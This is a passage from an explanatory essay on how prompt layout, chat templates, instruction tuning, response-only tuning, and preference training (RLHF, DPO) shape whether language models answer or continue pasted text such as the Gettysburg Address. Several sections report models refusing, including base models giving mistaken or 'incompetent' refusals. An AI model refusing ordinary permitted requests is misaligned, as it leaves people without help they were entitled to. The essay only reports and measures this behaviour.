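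A test on Pythia 12B, a base model, shows more directly how much a short description can change a model's responses. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* reports giving the model harmful requests with only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around them. It refused 13% of them, and much of its other output was nonsense. When the commenter used Vicuna's layout, which opens by describing a curious user and an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", the model refused every harmful request.

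A refusal is an assistant-style response because it is addressed to the person who made the request. Many of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent, where the reply is that the model doesn't understand or can't help. The model hadn't become a good assistant. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the change from 13% to 100% must come from the prompt. The two prompts differed in the description and slightly in their labels, and the description is the more obvious cause.

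### When a base model cannot use the template

The examples so far used ordinary words to mark the speakers. Marking them with special tokens can fail completely with a base model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) wanted to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" When they gave the base version prompts in the chat format, it produced "token-level gibberish". They concluded that it could not parse the special tokens and that the chat format is a product of post-training.

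Each token in a model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them as the token appears in text. If a special token never occurs in pre-training, its embedding carries no useful information, so a prompt in the chat format contains several meaningless tokens where the speaker changes. The word "Assistant" followed by a colon doesn't have this problem, because both appear often in pre-training text. That would explain why Qwen3-1.7B-Base failed with its family's template while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base worked with Thomas's plain transcript.

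Other base models did better with special tokens. Kissane and colleagues were surprised that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with Qwen's template, and they used it unchanged. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when they used Gemma's template, so they replaced the label "model" with "assistant", added a colon after each speaker's label, and used this version for their tests. The special tokens stayed in place, so the improvement must have come from the changes to ordinary words and punctuation. "Assistant" followed by a colon is easier to recognize as a speaker's label in a transcript than "model" on a line of its own.

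The two results for Qwen are hard to reconcile, because an older, smaller base model handled the template and a newer, larger one did not. The special tokens may have appeared in only one model's pre-training data. It can also matter whether the software passes a marker to the model as one special token or as a string of ordinary characters. Neither result supports a general rule about base models and chat templates, so researchers have to check each model.

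### Separating the layout from the training

Separating the effect of the layout from the effect of training requires testing all four combinations of model and prompt. The table gives documented observations for each combination, but they come from different models and prompts.

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about two former colleagues. The base version of Ministral continued a request about World War I as a homework-help page. | Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled the template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish. |
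| Chat or instruction-tuned model | The completion version of GPT-3.5 continued 500-word openings of published texts. | The chat version of Qwen3-1.7B answered a question about what fascinated it. ChatGPT explained "Four score and seven years ago". |

Comparing results within a row shows the effect of the layout, because the training stays the same, while comparing results within a column shows the effect of training. In the right-hand column, the same kind of layout produced an answer from the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B but gibberish from the base version. A template alone is therefore not enough, and its effect depends on the model's training. In this family, post-training evidently taught the model what the markers mean.

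The case of a chat model given plain text matters most for the speech example, but it has the weakest evidence. The completion version of GPT-3.5 is only a rough stand-in for a chat model, but its continuations suggest that a trained model needs some sign of a conversation before it answers. The sign doesn't have to match the layout used in training. Thomas had earlier got good answers from another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, with the plain transcript prompt. He thought it was a base model, but later learned that OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions. He was impressed that this tuning carried over to his improvised format.

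Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B using different prompt formats. The chat version used the chat template, but the base version could not, so they gave it plain prompts that started "Answer the following question". For introspective questions, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's responses and fewer than 9% of the base model's, while "experience" appeared in 35% and 15%. Post-training probably accounts for part of the difference, but the researchers say that their comparison mixes its effect with that of the prompts. They suggest, but did not run, a cleaner test that involves prompting the base model with sample exchanges in a matching format.

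A cleaner test with the Gettysburg Address would use an open model available in both base and chat versions. Each version would get the speech's first six words plain, in a transcript that marks turns with ordinary words, and in the official chat template. The transcript is needed because a base model that fails with the template may simply not understand its markers. If the chat version continued the plain words but explained them in the other two layouts, it would have both abilities, and the layout would determine which one it used. If it explained the plain words too, its habit of answering would no longer depend on the format.

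### Why some base models answer like assistants

The top row of that comparison also holds less consistently than it used to, because developers have changed what goes into pre-training. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, the researcher Lawrence Chan pointed to the technical report on Qwen2, a model family from 2024. According to the report, the pre-training data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text generated by the earlier Qwen1.5 models. A model trained on such data has been trained on many requests followed by good responses before post-training starts. Chan thinks this is why the Qwen2 base models reliably follow both Qwen's chat template and a plain layout with "User" and "Assistant", and it is why he considers them quite far from traditional base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

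The discussion turned into a disagreement over what a base model is. One participant argued that a model trained on instruction data near the end of pre-training is still learning to predict the next token. Another agreed but said that the model was no longer just predicting text "on the internet", since some of the text was synthetic or privately written. Both are right. Qwen2's base versions count as base models because of their stage of training, but they have already learned from their data what conversations with an assistant look like, so the label "base" is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a request.

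Text from the open web can have a similar effect, even if the developer didn't intend it. People have posted ChatGPT's replies online since its release in November 2022, so later collections of web text probably contain some of them. Kissane and colleagues suggest this may be why newer base models refuse requests the way a chatbot would. Filtering may also contribute. Chan noted that Google had removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's pre-training data, which could leave refusals as the more common response to harmful requests.

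Pythia helps test these explanations because its training data, a public collection called the Pile, dates from before ChatGPT. Someone replying to the report of the test could find no examples of such refusals in the Pile. Pythia still refused some of the requests when the prompt had only speaker labels, and all of them when the prompt described a polite assistant. Ordinary text about people who help and decline to help was apparently enough to produce a crude version of the behavior. Later data seems to have made it more fluent and easier to trigger. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, for example, needed only a short introduction.

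An assistant-like reply from a base model is thus weak evidence that the developer secretly post-trained it, although one reader of the post suspected this. Without a full account of the training data, an outsider can't easily tell hidden post-training from instruction data mixed into pre-training. Thomas found no mention of instruction training on the model card for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, but a model card is a short summary and may leave out part of the data.

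Adding conversations to the training data should not stop a modern base model from reciting a famous text when the prompt is only its opening words. The data still contains copies of the Gettysburg Address, and in plain text those copies still make "our" by far the most likely word after "Four score and seven years ago". The added conversations should matter more when the prompt hints at a conversation. A speaker's label that GPT-2 could not use may be enough to make a current base model explain the line.

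## How instruction tuning teaches answering from examples

Whether a base model answers like an assistant depends on its pre-training data and on small details of the prompt. Developers make it do so more reliably by training it further on examples of good answers. This is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning in many papers, because each example includes the output the model should produce. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts went into a model's training, describes it as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the next-token loss. The objective is therefore the same as in pre-training, but the data and the choice of tokens that count towards the loss are different.

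### From an example to an update

Developers first collect prompts, such as exam questions, coding tasks and messages people have sent to chatbots. For each prompt, a person or another model writes a good response. One example could pair "Four score and seven years ago" with a reply that starts "This is the opening of the Gettysburg Address".

A program then puts each pair into the chat template. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a layout with a user tag, the instruction, an assistant tag, the response and a token that marks the end.

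The model reads the whole example and estimates the next token at every position. In pre-training, all of these estimates count towards the loss. In instruction tuning, a mask leaves out the estimates for the prompt. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the loss as:

L = −Σᵢ δᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and the mask δᵢ is 1 if that token belongs to the response and 0 if it doesn't. If δᵢ were 1 everywhere, the formula would give the pre-training loss for the whole text. If an example has 15 tokens of prompt and template, 40 tokens of response and one end marker, the mask keeps 41 terms and drops the other 15.

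The mask only stops the model from being trained to predict what the user typed. The model still receives "Four score and seven years ago" as input, and every estimate in the reply depends on those words.

Finally, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss, as in pre-training, and works through the examples in batches.

The end marker normally counts as part of the response, so the model also learns when to stop, which Thomas's Qwen base model failed to do. By training on thousands of answers, each followed by an end marker, a tuned model learns to give the marker a high probability once an answer is complete.

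Instruction tuning conventionally gives the prompt no weight in the loss, but some researchers have tried alternatives. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), which covers 525 models trained with various weights on prompt and response tokens, reports that earlier work found scoring the prompt helped only when long prompts came with brief responses or when there were few training examples. The complete Gettysburg Address followed by a short explanation fits the first case. Scoring Lincoln's words would still change little, because a model that has memorised them already predicts them with almost no loss.

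### One update in numbers

A toy calculation shows how a single training example changes what the model is likely to write. Suppose that a base model has read Lincoln's first six words in a chat template. For the first token of the reply, it gives a probability of 0.60 to a token that continues the speech, 0.05 to a token that begins an explanation, and 0.35 to everything else, treated here as one token. The reply in the training example begins with the explanation token, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

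The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The gradient for a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. For this loss, it equals the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target, so the gradients are 0.60, −0.95 and 0.35. Training reduces the loss by moving the logits against the gradient. With a step size of 1, the logit for the continuation falls by 0.60, the one for the explanation rises by 0.95, and the one for everything else falls by 0.35.

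The new probabilities are proportional to 0.60 × e^−0.60, 0.05 × e^0.95 and 0.35 × e^−0.35, which come to 0.329, 0.129 and 0.247. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table. Each later row repeats this step with the same example.

| | Continues the speech | Begins an explanation | Everything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 3.00 |
| After one update | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.70 |
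| After two updates | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| After three updates | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

After one update, the explanation is more than three times as likely as before, but greedy decoding would still pick the continuation. After the second, it would pick the explanation. Someone who looked only at greedy outputs would see a sudden switch, although the probabilities moved gradually. With sampling, the continuation would still come up about one time in five after the third update, which may partly explain why chat models sometimes continue a text unexpectedly.

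Instruction tuning takes the most probability from the continuation because the continuation had the most to begin with. The loss treats every token except the target as wrong, whether it would have led to a perfect recitation or to nonsense. Nobody judged the continuation to be a bad reply, and a user who wanted the whole speech might have preferred it.

Unlike the toy example, real training can't directly move the logits for a single prompt, because it changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. An example about Lincoln therefore slightly changes how the model replies to a line of Shakespeare, and an example about cooking slightly changes how it replies to a line from Lincoln. Each training step is also much smaller than the one in the table.

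### Where the examples come from

Early instruction tuning reused existing research datasets. Google's FLAN project (2021), for example, rewrote datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering as written instructions with answers. Models trained on such data can carry out kinds of tasks that were not in it, and *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), which compares instruction tuning with how humans learn from instructions, notes that they sometimes match or beat larger untuned models. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), people wrote good responses to the kinds of requests that customers sent, and OpenAI also collected comparisons between responses for a later stage of training. Hewitt and colleagues describe how, after ChatGPT came out, developers concentrated on datasets that reflect what users want rather than standard research tasks.

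A current open recipe, used for the Olmo 3 models from the research institute Ai2, is much larger. Ai2 publishes the training data along with the models. The Instruct version, meant for ordinary chat, is tuned on about 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown by source. About 302,000 examples, or one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another 228,000 show the use of software tools, 186,000 are Python programming problems, 137,000 contain precise constraints on the response, and 99,000 concern science. The set also includes 69 examples with fixed answers.

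The tuning set is still tiny compared with the pre-training data. One pass over it takes 1.16 billion tokens, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), which used the set on several other models. That is about 550 tokens per example. Olmo 3 7B had already trained on 6 trillion tokens (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026), so one pass adds only about 0.02%. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, tuned the same base model with two passes, which would add less than 0.04%.

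The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar set that Ai2 built for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering. That set has 2.27 million examples, most of them about mathematics, science and code, and under 4% come from WildChat. Other chat models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses. Ai2 removed examples that mentioned other developers and reduced the number of simple greetings and requests for images.

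When chat models write the training responses, habits can pass from one model to the next. If DeepSeek R1 tends to explain a famous quotation, a model tuned on its responses will probably do so too, even if no one decided that this was the best reply. Ai2 doesn't report whether this happened with quotations.

Tuning sets have kept growing. OLMo 2 used about 939,000 prompts. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), the report on an open model family, lists 3,707,851 text samples for instruction following, reasoning, code, several languages and safety. About 250,000 of them refer to the model's identity, mostly through a system prompt. A set like this covers far more kinds of request than the early ones did, but it can't include everything somebody might paste.

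### Telling answers from continuations

Researchers at the company Writer built a measure called the Instruction Following Score (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023, *Becoming self-instruct*). It is the share of a model's outputs that look like answers rather than continuations of the prompt.

Researchers took the first instruction and response from each conversation in a public dataset, joined them into one text and cut it at different places. For example, a cut after "What if" leaves "people had 40 legs?" as a continuation, while a cut at the end of the question leaves a proper response. They trained a small classifier to tell continuations from responses, and it was right 97% of the time on held-out examples. They then gave each model 7,340 instructions, about half of which broke off early.

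By one definition, a model that follows instructions should respond to an unfinished instruction by answering it or asking for more context, never by completing it. ChatGPT would not meet this definition because, when given "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate", it continued the speech to the end. Many users would still have been happy with that reply.

The table shows the share of answer-like outputs without any added prompt text.

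| Model | All instructions | Unfinished | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (base) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 13B (base) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| davinci (base) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 (base) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (chat) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 (chat) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Most base models gave answer-like outputs for about half of the complete instructions, since an answer is a natural continuation of a question. They did so for less than a fifth of the unfinished instructions. Text-davinci-003, the tuned model that Thomas had mistaken for a base model, scored between the base models and GPT-3.5-turbo. It answered most complete instructions but continued most unfinished ones. OpenAI offered it as a plain-text model, while GPT-3.5-turbo uses a chat layout, so the layout, further training or both could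 explain why GPT-3.5-turbo answered more of the unfinished instructions.

An opening line such as "Four score and seven years ago" is more like the fragments than the complete questions, so these results suggest that a tuned model without a chat layout may well continue it. The completion version of GPT-3.5 did continue openings from published texts. The comparison with the fragments is inexact, because they came from requests, not famous speeches.

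GPT-2 is a worse assistant than text-davinci-003, so its high score shows a weakness in the measure. The classifier checks only the form of the output, not its quality or relevance to the prompt. GPT-2 probably often started a new sentence on an unrelated subject, which the classifier would count as an answer.

AlShikh and colleagues also tracked the score while tuning LLaMA 7B and 13B on about 410,000 example conversations. It levelled off between 0.9 and 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data. The larger model seemed to reach that level slightly sooner, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

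The researchers also wrote 100 questions about preferences, such as whether cats or dogs are the better pet, and measured how often the models avoided taking sides. Most of the change in this behavior happened after the first 8,000 examples, when the models already answered almost everything. The models therefore learned to answer early, while at least one aspect of what they said took much longer to change. The two phases might overlap with a different tuning set or trait.

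The prompt may explain part of the early rise. AlShikh and colleagues tuned the models with a short suffix after each instruction, taken from an earlier model, Alpaca. Without any tuning, adding that suffix raised the score of LLaMA 7B from 0.34 to 0.75 and that of LLaMA 13B from 0.31 to 0.81. If the later tests also included the suffix, tuning produced only the gains beyond those scores. That would agree with what Thomas and others found with transcripts, where a few added words made some base models answer.

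### Training on responses without the instructions

If 8,000 examples are enough, the model can't be learning a separate answer for each kind of request. An, Kim and Kim proposed that base models have already learned which responses go with which instructions and only lack the tendency to write responses. They tested this with Response Tuning, which removes the instructions from the training data. Each example contains only the assistant tag and a response, so the model might train on a three-day plan for Paris without the request for it. At test time, the model gets the instruction and the full template as usual.

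They applied the method to four base models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, using the responses from three public datasets. Three students rated the replies to 805 instructions. They found 5% of the replies from untuned Llama 3.1 8B acceptable. After training on only the 52,000 responses in the Alpaca dataset, the figure was 97%, compared with 99% after training on complete instruction-response pairs. The gap was wider with other data, such as the Dolly dataset, where the figures were 87% and 96%.

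Hewitt and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test with a stricter comparison. They trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on about 1,000 responses from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen dataset. They then used a language model to compare each model's replies with those of the same base model tuned on the full instruction-response pairs, where a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. The models trained only on responses won about 43% of the time, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

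Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training data could have revealed the instructions. Some responses start by restating the question, so the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 it identified. The win rate for OLMo hardly changed. They also replaced "user" and "assistant" in the tags with A and B, in case those words already suggested a conversation to the model. Llama 2 still won 41.8% of the time, so the meaning of the labels can explain only a small part of the effect.

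Their explanation depends on the difference between ranking responses and producing them. They compared the probability a model gives to the correct response to an instruction with the probability it gives to a good response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama 2 gave the correct response a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the tuned version did so in 77.4%. The base model could already match responses to instructions about as well as the tuned one, but it gave even higher probabilities to text that wasn't a response.

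In the toy example, suppose the base model gives 0.60 to continuing the speech, 0.05 to explaining it, 0.001 to a pancake recipe and 0.349 to everything else. Training on responses alone provides no information about Lincoln, so suppose it makes both the explanation and the recipe 30 times as likely relative to the continuation and everything else. The new probabilities are 0.24 for the continuation, 0.61 for the explanation, 0.01 for the recipe and 0.14 for everything else. The explanation, rather than the recipe, becomes the most likely output because the base model already ranked it far higher. In practice, training would not raise all responses equally.

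A recent result on another ability fits this account. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 keep track of things in a story. Tuning improved their answers to explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve their performance on an implicit version of the task, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning seems to have helped the models express what they could already track, without making them better at tracking.

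Models trained without instructions follow requests less closely. An, Kim and Kim used a test that breaks each request into separate requirements. Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the requirements after training on instruction-response pairs and 69% after training on responses only. One request was for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained only on responses put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

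They also mixed refusals into the responses, again without the harmful requests that had prompted them. With 500 refusals added to 1,000 Alpaca responses, Gemma 2 9B refused 88% of harmful requests, nearly as many as the 92% it refused after training on request-response pairs. The method worked much less well for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 62% compared with 91% after training on pairs, and for Mistral 7B, which refused 49% compared with 89%. The models could therefore work out to some extent which requests called for a refusal.

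A model can learn to answer requests from text that wasn't written as an answer. An, Kim and Kim had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 passages from news articles in a friendly assistant's style, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The trained model explained how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette. GPT-4 rated its replies 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model. Because the passages had been rewritten, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary journalism would have the same effect.

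### Narrow tasks and three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues also trained models each on a single kind of task, using both instructions and responses. One set paired requests such as "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" with the poems themselves. Others contained school mathematics problems, short Python programs, recipes or records of chess games. No set had more than 1,000 examples. The table shows how often each model beat the same base model tuned on the full range of LIMA examples.

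| What the base model received | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not tested |

Training on one task made the models answer many other requests, except when that task was chess. When the researchers asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems wrote an ordinary prose explanation. The model trained on mathematics also answered most questions normally, but it often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training data marks answers. It used the full style of the mathematics examples only when a question closely resembled them.

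The poems are relevant to pasted speeches because many of them are famous, and Hewitt and colleagues note that the base models may have memorised them already. The correct response in those examples was to recite a known text word for word, yet the models learned to answer unrelated questions. Training a model to recite when asked evidently doesn't make it recite in reply to everything. The researchers didn't try pasting in the first line of a poem without a request, which would have shown whether the model explained the line or continued it.

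This effect has a limit, because models trained on chess games replied to almost every request with more chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models learned to start every reply with a common opening move, since nearly all games begin with one of a few. Once a reply starts with a chess move, the most probable continuation is another one.

The last row of the table involves no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a small program that gives each possible next token a score, and combined it with the untuned Llama 2. In a formula, the probability of token w after text x becomes:

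p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of these products over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive rule score increases a token's chances, and a negative one reduces them.

The program contains three rules. The first steadily raises the score of the end marker as the reply gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the score of "I" by 5 because the base model often began mistaken refusals with that word. This divides the probability of "I" relative to other tokens by about 150. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. In the published code, this includes tokens in the user's message, so the rule also discourages the model from repeating the prompt.

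Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons with all three rules and 10.4% without the rule about the end marker, the largest drop from removing any one rule. Stopping at the right point is thus a considerable part of behaving like an assistant. None of the rules contains information about what makes a good answer, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model.

A model that wins 24% of comparisons still loses most of them, and Hewitt and colleagues describe two of the three sample replies they print from the rule-based version as less than good. They regard a win rate above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, which is a loose standard. Both base models' pre-training data may also have included some instructions, which could explain the results. This is less likely because the developers of OLMo 7B did not add any on purpose, and its results were similar to those of Llama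 2.

### Why unfamiliar pastes still get answers

Nobody could write a training example for every text a user might paste, and the experiments suggest why this isn't necessary. Tuning sets contain recipes, programs, jokes and proofs, but in nearly all the examples, the text after the assistant tag responds to the user's message. It usually starts a new piece of text instead of finishing the user's sentence. Since training changes shared parameters, every example reinforces this pattern, while the details of any one subject get much less reinforcement. When the pasted text is a Lincoln speech, the base model's existing knowledge then makes a comment on Lincoln more likely than a comment on an unrelated subject.

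Instruction tuning data may also include inputs similar to a pasted speech. WildChat records what people typed into ChatGPT, and people sometimes send a passage with no request. Olmo 3's Instruct set includes roughly 302,000 WildChat examples, and some probably pair a bare quotation with an explanation. Tuning would then teach this response directly, so there would be less need to explain it by generalisation from other examples.

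The same data probably includes requests to continue a story or finish a poem. A model tuned on both kinds of example should learn to continue a text when the message calls for it. That fits the Czech project, where a one-line request was enough. The model may also sometimes continue a text when the request is only implied, as when a line breaks off mid-thought.

Because Ai2 publishes its tuning data, researchers could measure how much the direct examples matter, meaning those in which the user's message is only a quotation or a pasted passage. They could tune one copy of the base model on the full data and another on the data without those examples, then give both copies the same famous lines in the chat template. If both copies explained the lines equally often, the habit would have to come from the other examples. The experiments described here did not test this, since their prompts were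 complete requests or fragments of requests.

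## How preference data ranks the possible replies

A pasted speech has more than one acceptable reply. Given "Four score and seven years ago", a chat model could name the speech, explain the line, ask what the user wants or continue the text. Instruction tuning usually shows the model only one of these, while preference data ranks them. Each record contains a prompt, two or more replies and a judgment of which is better. Here is an invented record for this prompt:

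| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Four score and seven years ago |
| Reply A | This is the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. A score is twenty years, so Lincoln means 87 years earlier, in 1776. |
| Reply B | our fathers brought forth on this continent, a new nation, conceived in Liberty |
| Judgment | A is better |

If other records rank the continuation above an irrelevant reply, the model can also learn that continuing the speech is second best.

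Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge two replies than to write a good one. Comparisons can also improve a model using replies that are not good enough to imitate. The *Olmo 3* report describes a test on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Further training to imitate responses from Qwen3 32B lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. When Ai2 instead trained it to prefer those same responses to ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, the score rose to 72.9.

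### From judgments to a reward

A record gives an order but not a distance. To get a distance, developers assume that every reply has a numerical reward and that a larger gap in reward makes a win more likely. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the explanation has a reward of 1 and the continuation a reward of 0. The explanation then wins 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%, of comparisons. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same result. The explanation would win 50% of comparisons with a gap of 0 and about 88% with a gap of 2.

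Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that produces one number for a prompt and reply. For each record, its loss is:

L = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual judgment. It has the same form as the next-token loss, except that the choice is between two replies instead of among tokens. The table shows the loss for three possible gaps, assuming that judges prefer the explanation 73.1% of the time.

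| Reward gap in favor of the explanation | Loss when the explanation wins | Loss when the continuation wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.66 |

The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, so training moves the reward model towards that value. Disagreement between judges keeps the gap from growing further. If every judge preferred the explanation, a larger gap would always give a lower loss, and only the limits of training would stop its growth.

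### From the reward to the model's replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes replies to prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then changes the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. If the chat model moved too far from them, it could find strange text that scores well for no good reason. The objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from the starting model, which is normally the instruction-tuned one:

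maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each possible reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability.

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

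π(reply) = π_ref(reply) × e^(r(reply)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the starting model explains the line 70% of the time and continues it 30% of the time, and that β is 0.5. The explanation gets a weight of 0.70 × e², or 5.17, and the continuation gets 0.30 × e⁰, or 0.30. Dividing 5.17 by the total of 5.47 gives the explanation a new probability of 94.5%. The next table compares this solution with leaving the model alone and with removing the continuation entirely.

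| Share of explanations | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (starting model) | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 94.5% (optimum) | 0.945 | 0.095 | 0.850 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.822 |

The judges in this example prefer the explanation only 73% of the time, but the trained model gives it 94.5% of the time. Preference training can therefore turn a moderate majority among judges into nearly uniform behavior. The result also depends on the penalty and the starting model. With a β of 1, the share of explanations would be 86%. With a β of 0.5 and a starting model that explained the line only 30% of the time, it would be 76%. Training would not introduce a reply that the starting model never gives, however high its reward.

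The example treats all explanations as one reply, but a real model spreads its probability over a huge number of wordings. Real training may also stop before reaching the optimum.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the reward depends only on how much the model has changed the probability of a reply. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the chat model:

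L = −ln σ(β ln [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β ln [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

Z cancels out because it is the same for both replies. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. At the optimum in the example, the ratios are 0.945 / 0.70 for the explanation and 0.055 / 0.30 for the continuation. Their logarithms are 0.30 and −1.70, and half the difference is 1, the original reward gap. With the same judgments and β, DPO and reinforcement learning therefore have the same ideal solution, though real runs can differ.

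DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and it gives more weight to pairs where the model still ranks the loser higher. If the explanation won every comparison in the data, the loss would keep falling as the continuation became less likely, so developers have to limit the amount of training. In Ai2's tests, two benchmark scores rose until training reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs lowered the scores or had no effect on them.

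### What OpenAI told its labellers

InstructGPT, an early model family, made RLHF a standard part of building chat models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Three quarters of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey were under 35.

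The labellers wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. OpenAI asked them to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. According to the instructions for the final evaluation, a user can specify a task indirectly by writing the start of the desired output. For example, if the prompt was "There once was a wise frog named Julius," labellers could assume that the task was to continue the story.

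By that standard, continuing "Four score and seven years ago" would have been a reasonable reply, and perhaps the best one. Labellers marked 15.5% of the comparison prompts in the training set as "continuation style". OpenAI took most of these prompts from its Playground, a web page where customers typed text for a model to complete, so many customers were probably used to getting continuations. The same instructions told labellers to decide close cases by asking which output they would rather get from a customer assistant, which might favor an explanation. Even so, OpenAI's early preference data did not train models to follow a general rule against continuing text.

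OpenAI trained the models in three stages, using about 13,000 prompts with example responses for instruction tuning, about 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each comparison prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. All model sizes used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model.

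Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the worked example, two judges who each prefer the explanation 73% of the time would agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so the choice there is closer than usual. Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so OpenAI could not see how divided opinion was on a particular prompt.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, though both models have 175 billion parameters. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3. These win rates combine the effects of training on example responses and preference training. The test prompts were designed for instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues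 also used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found similar results.

### Judgments by AI models

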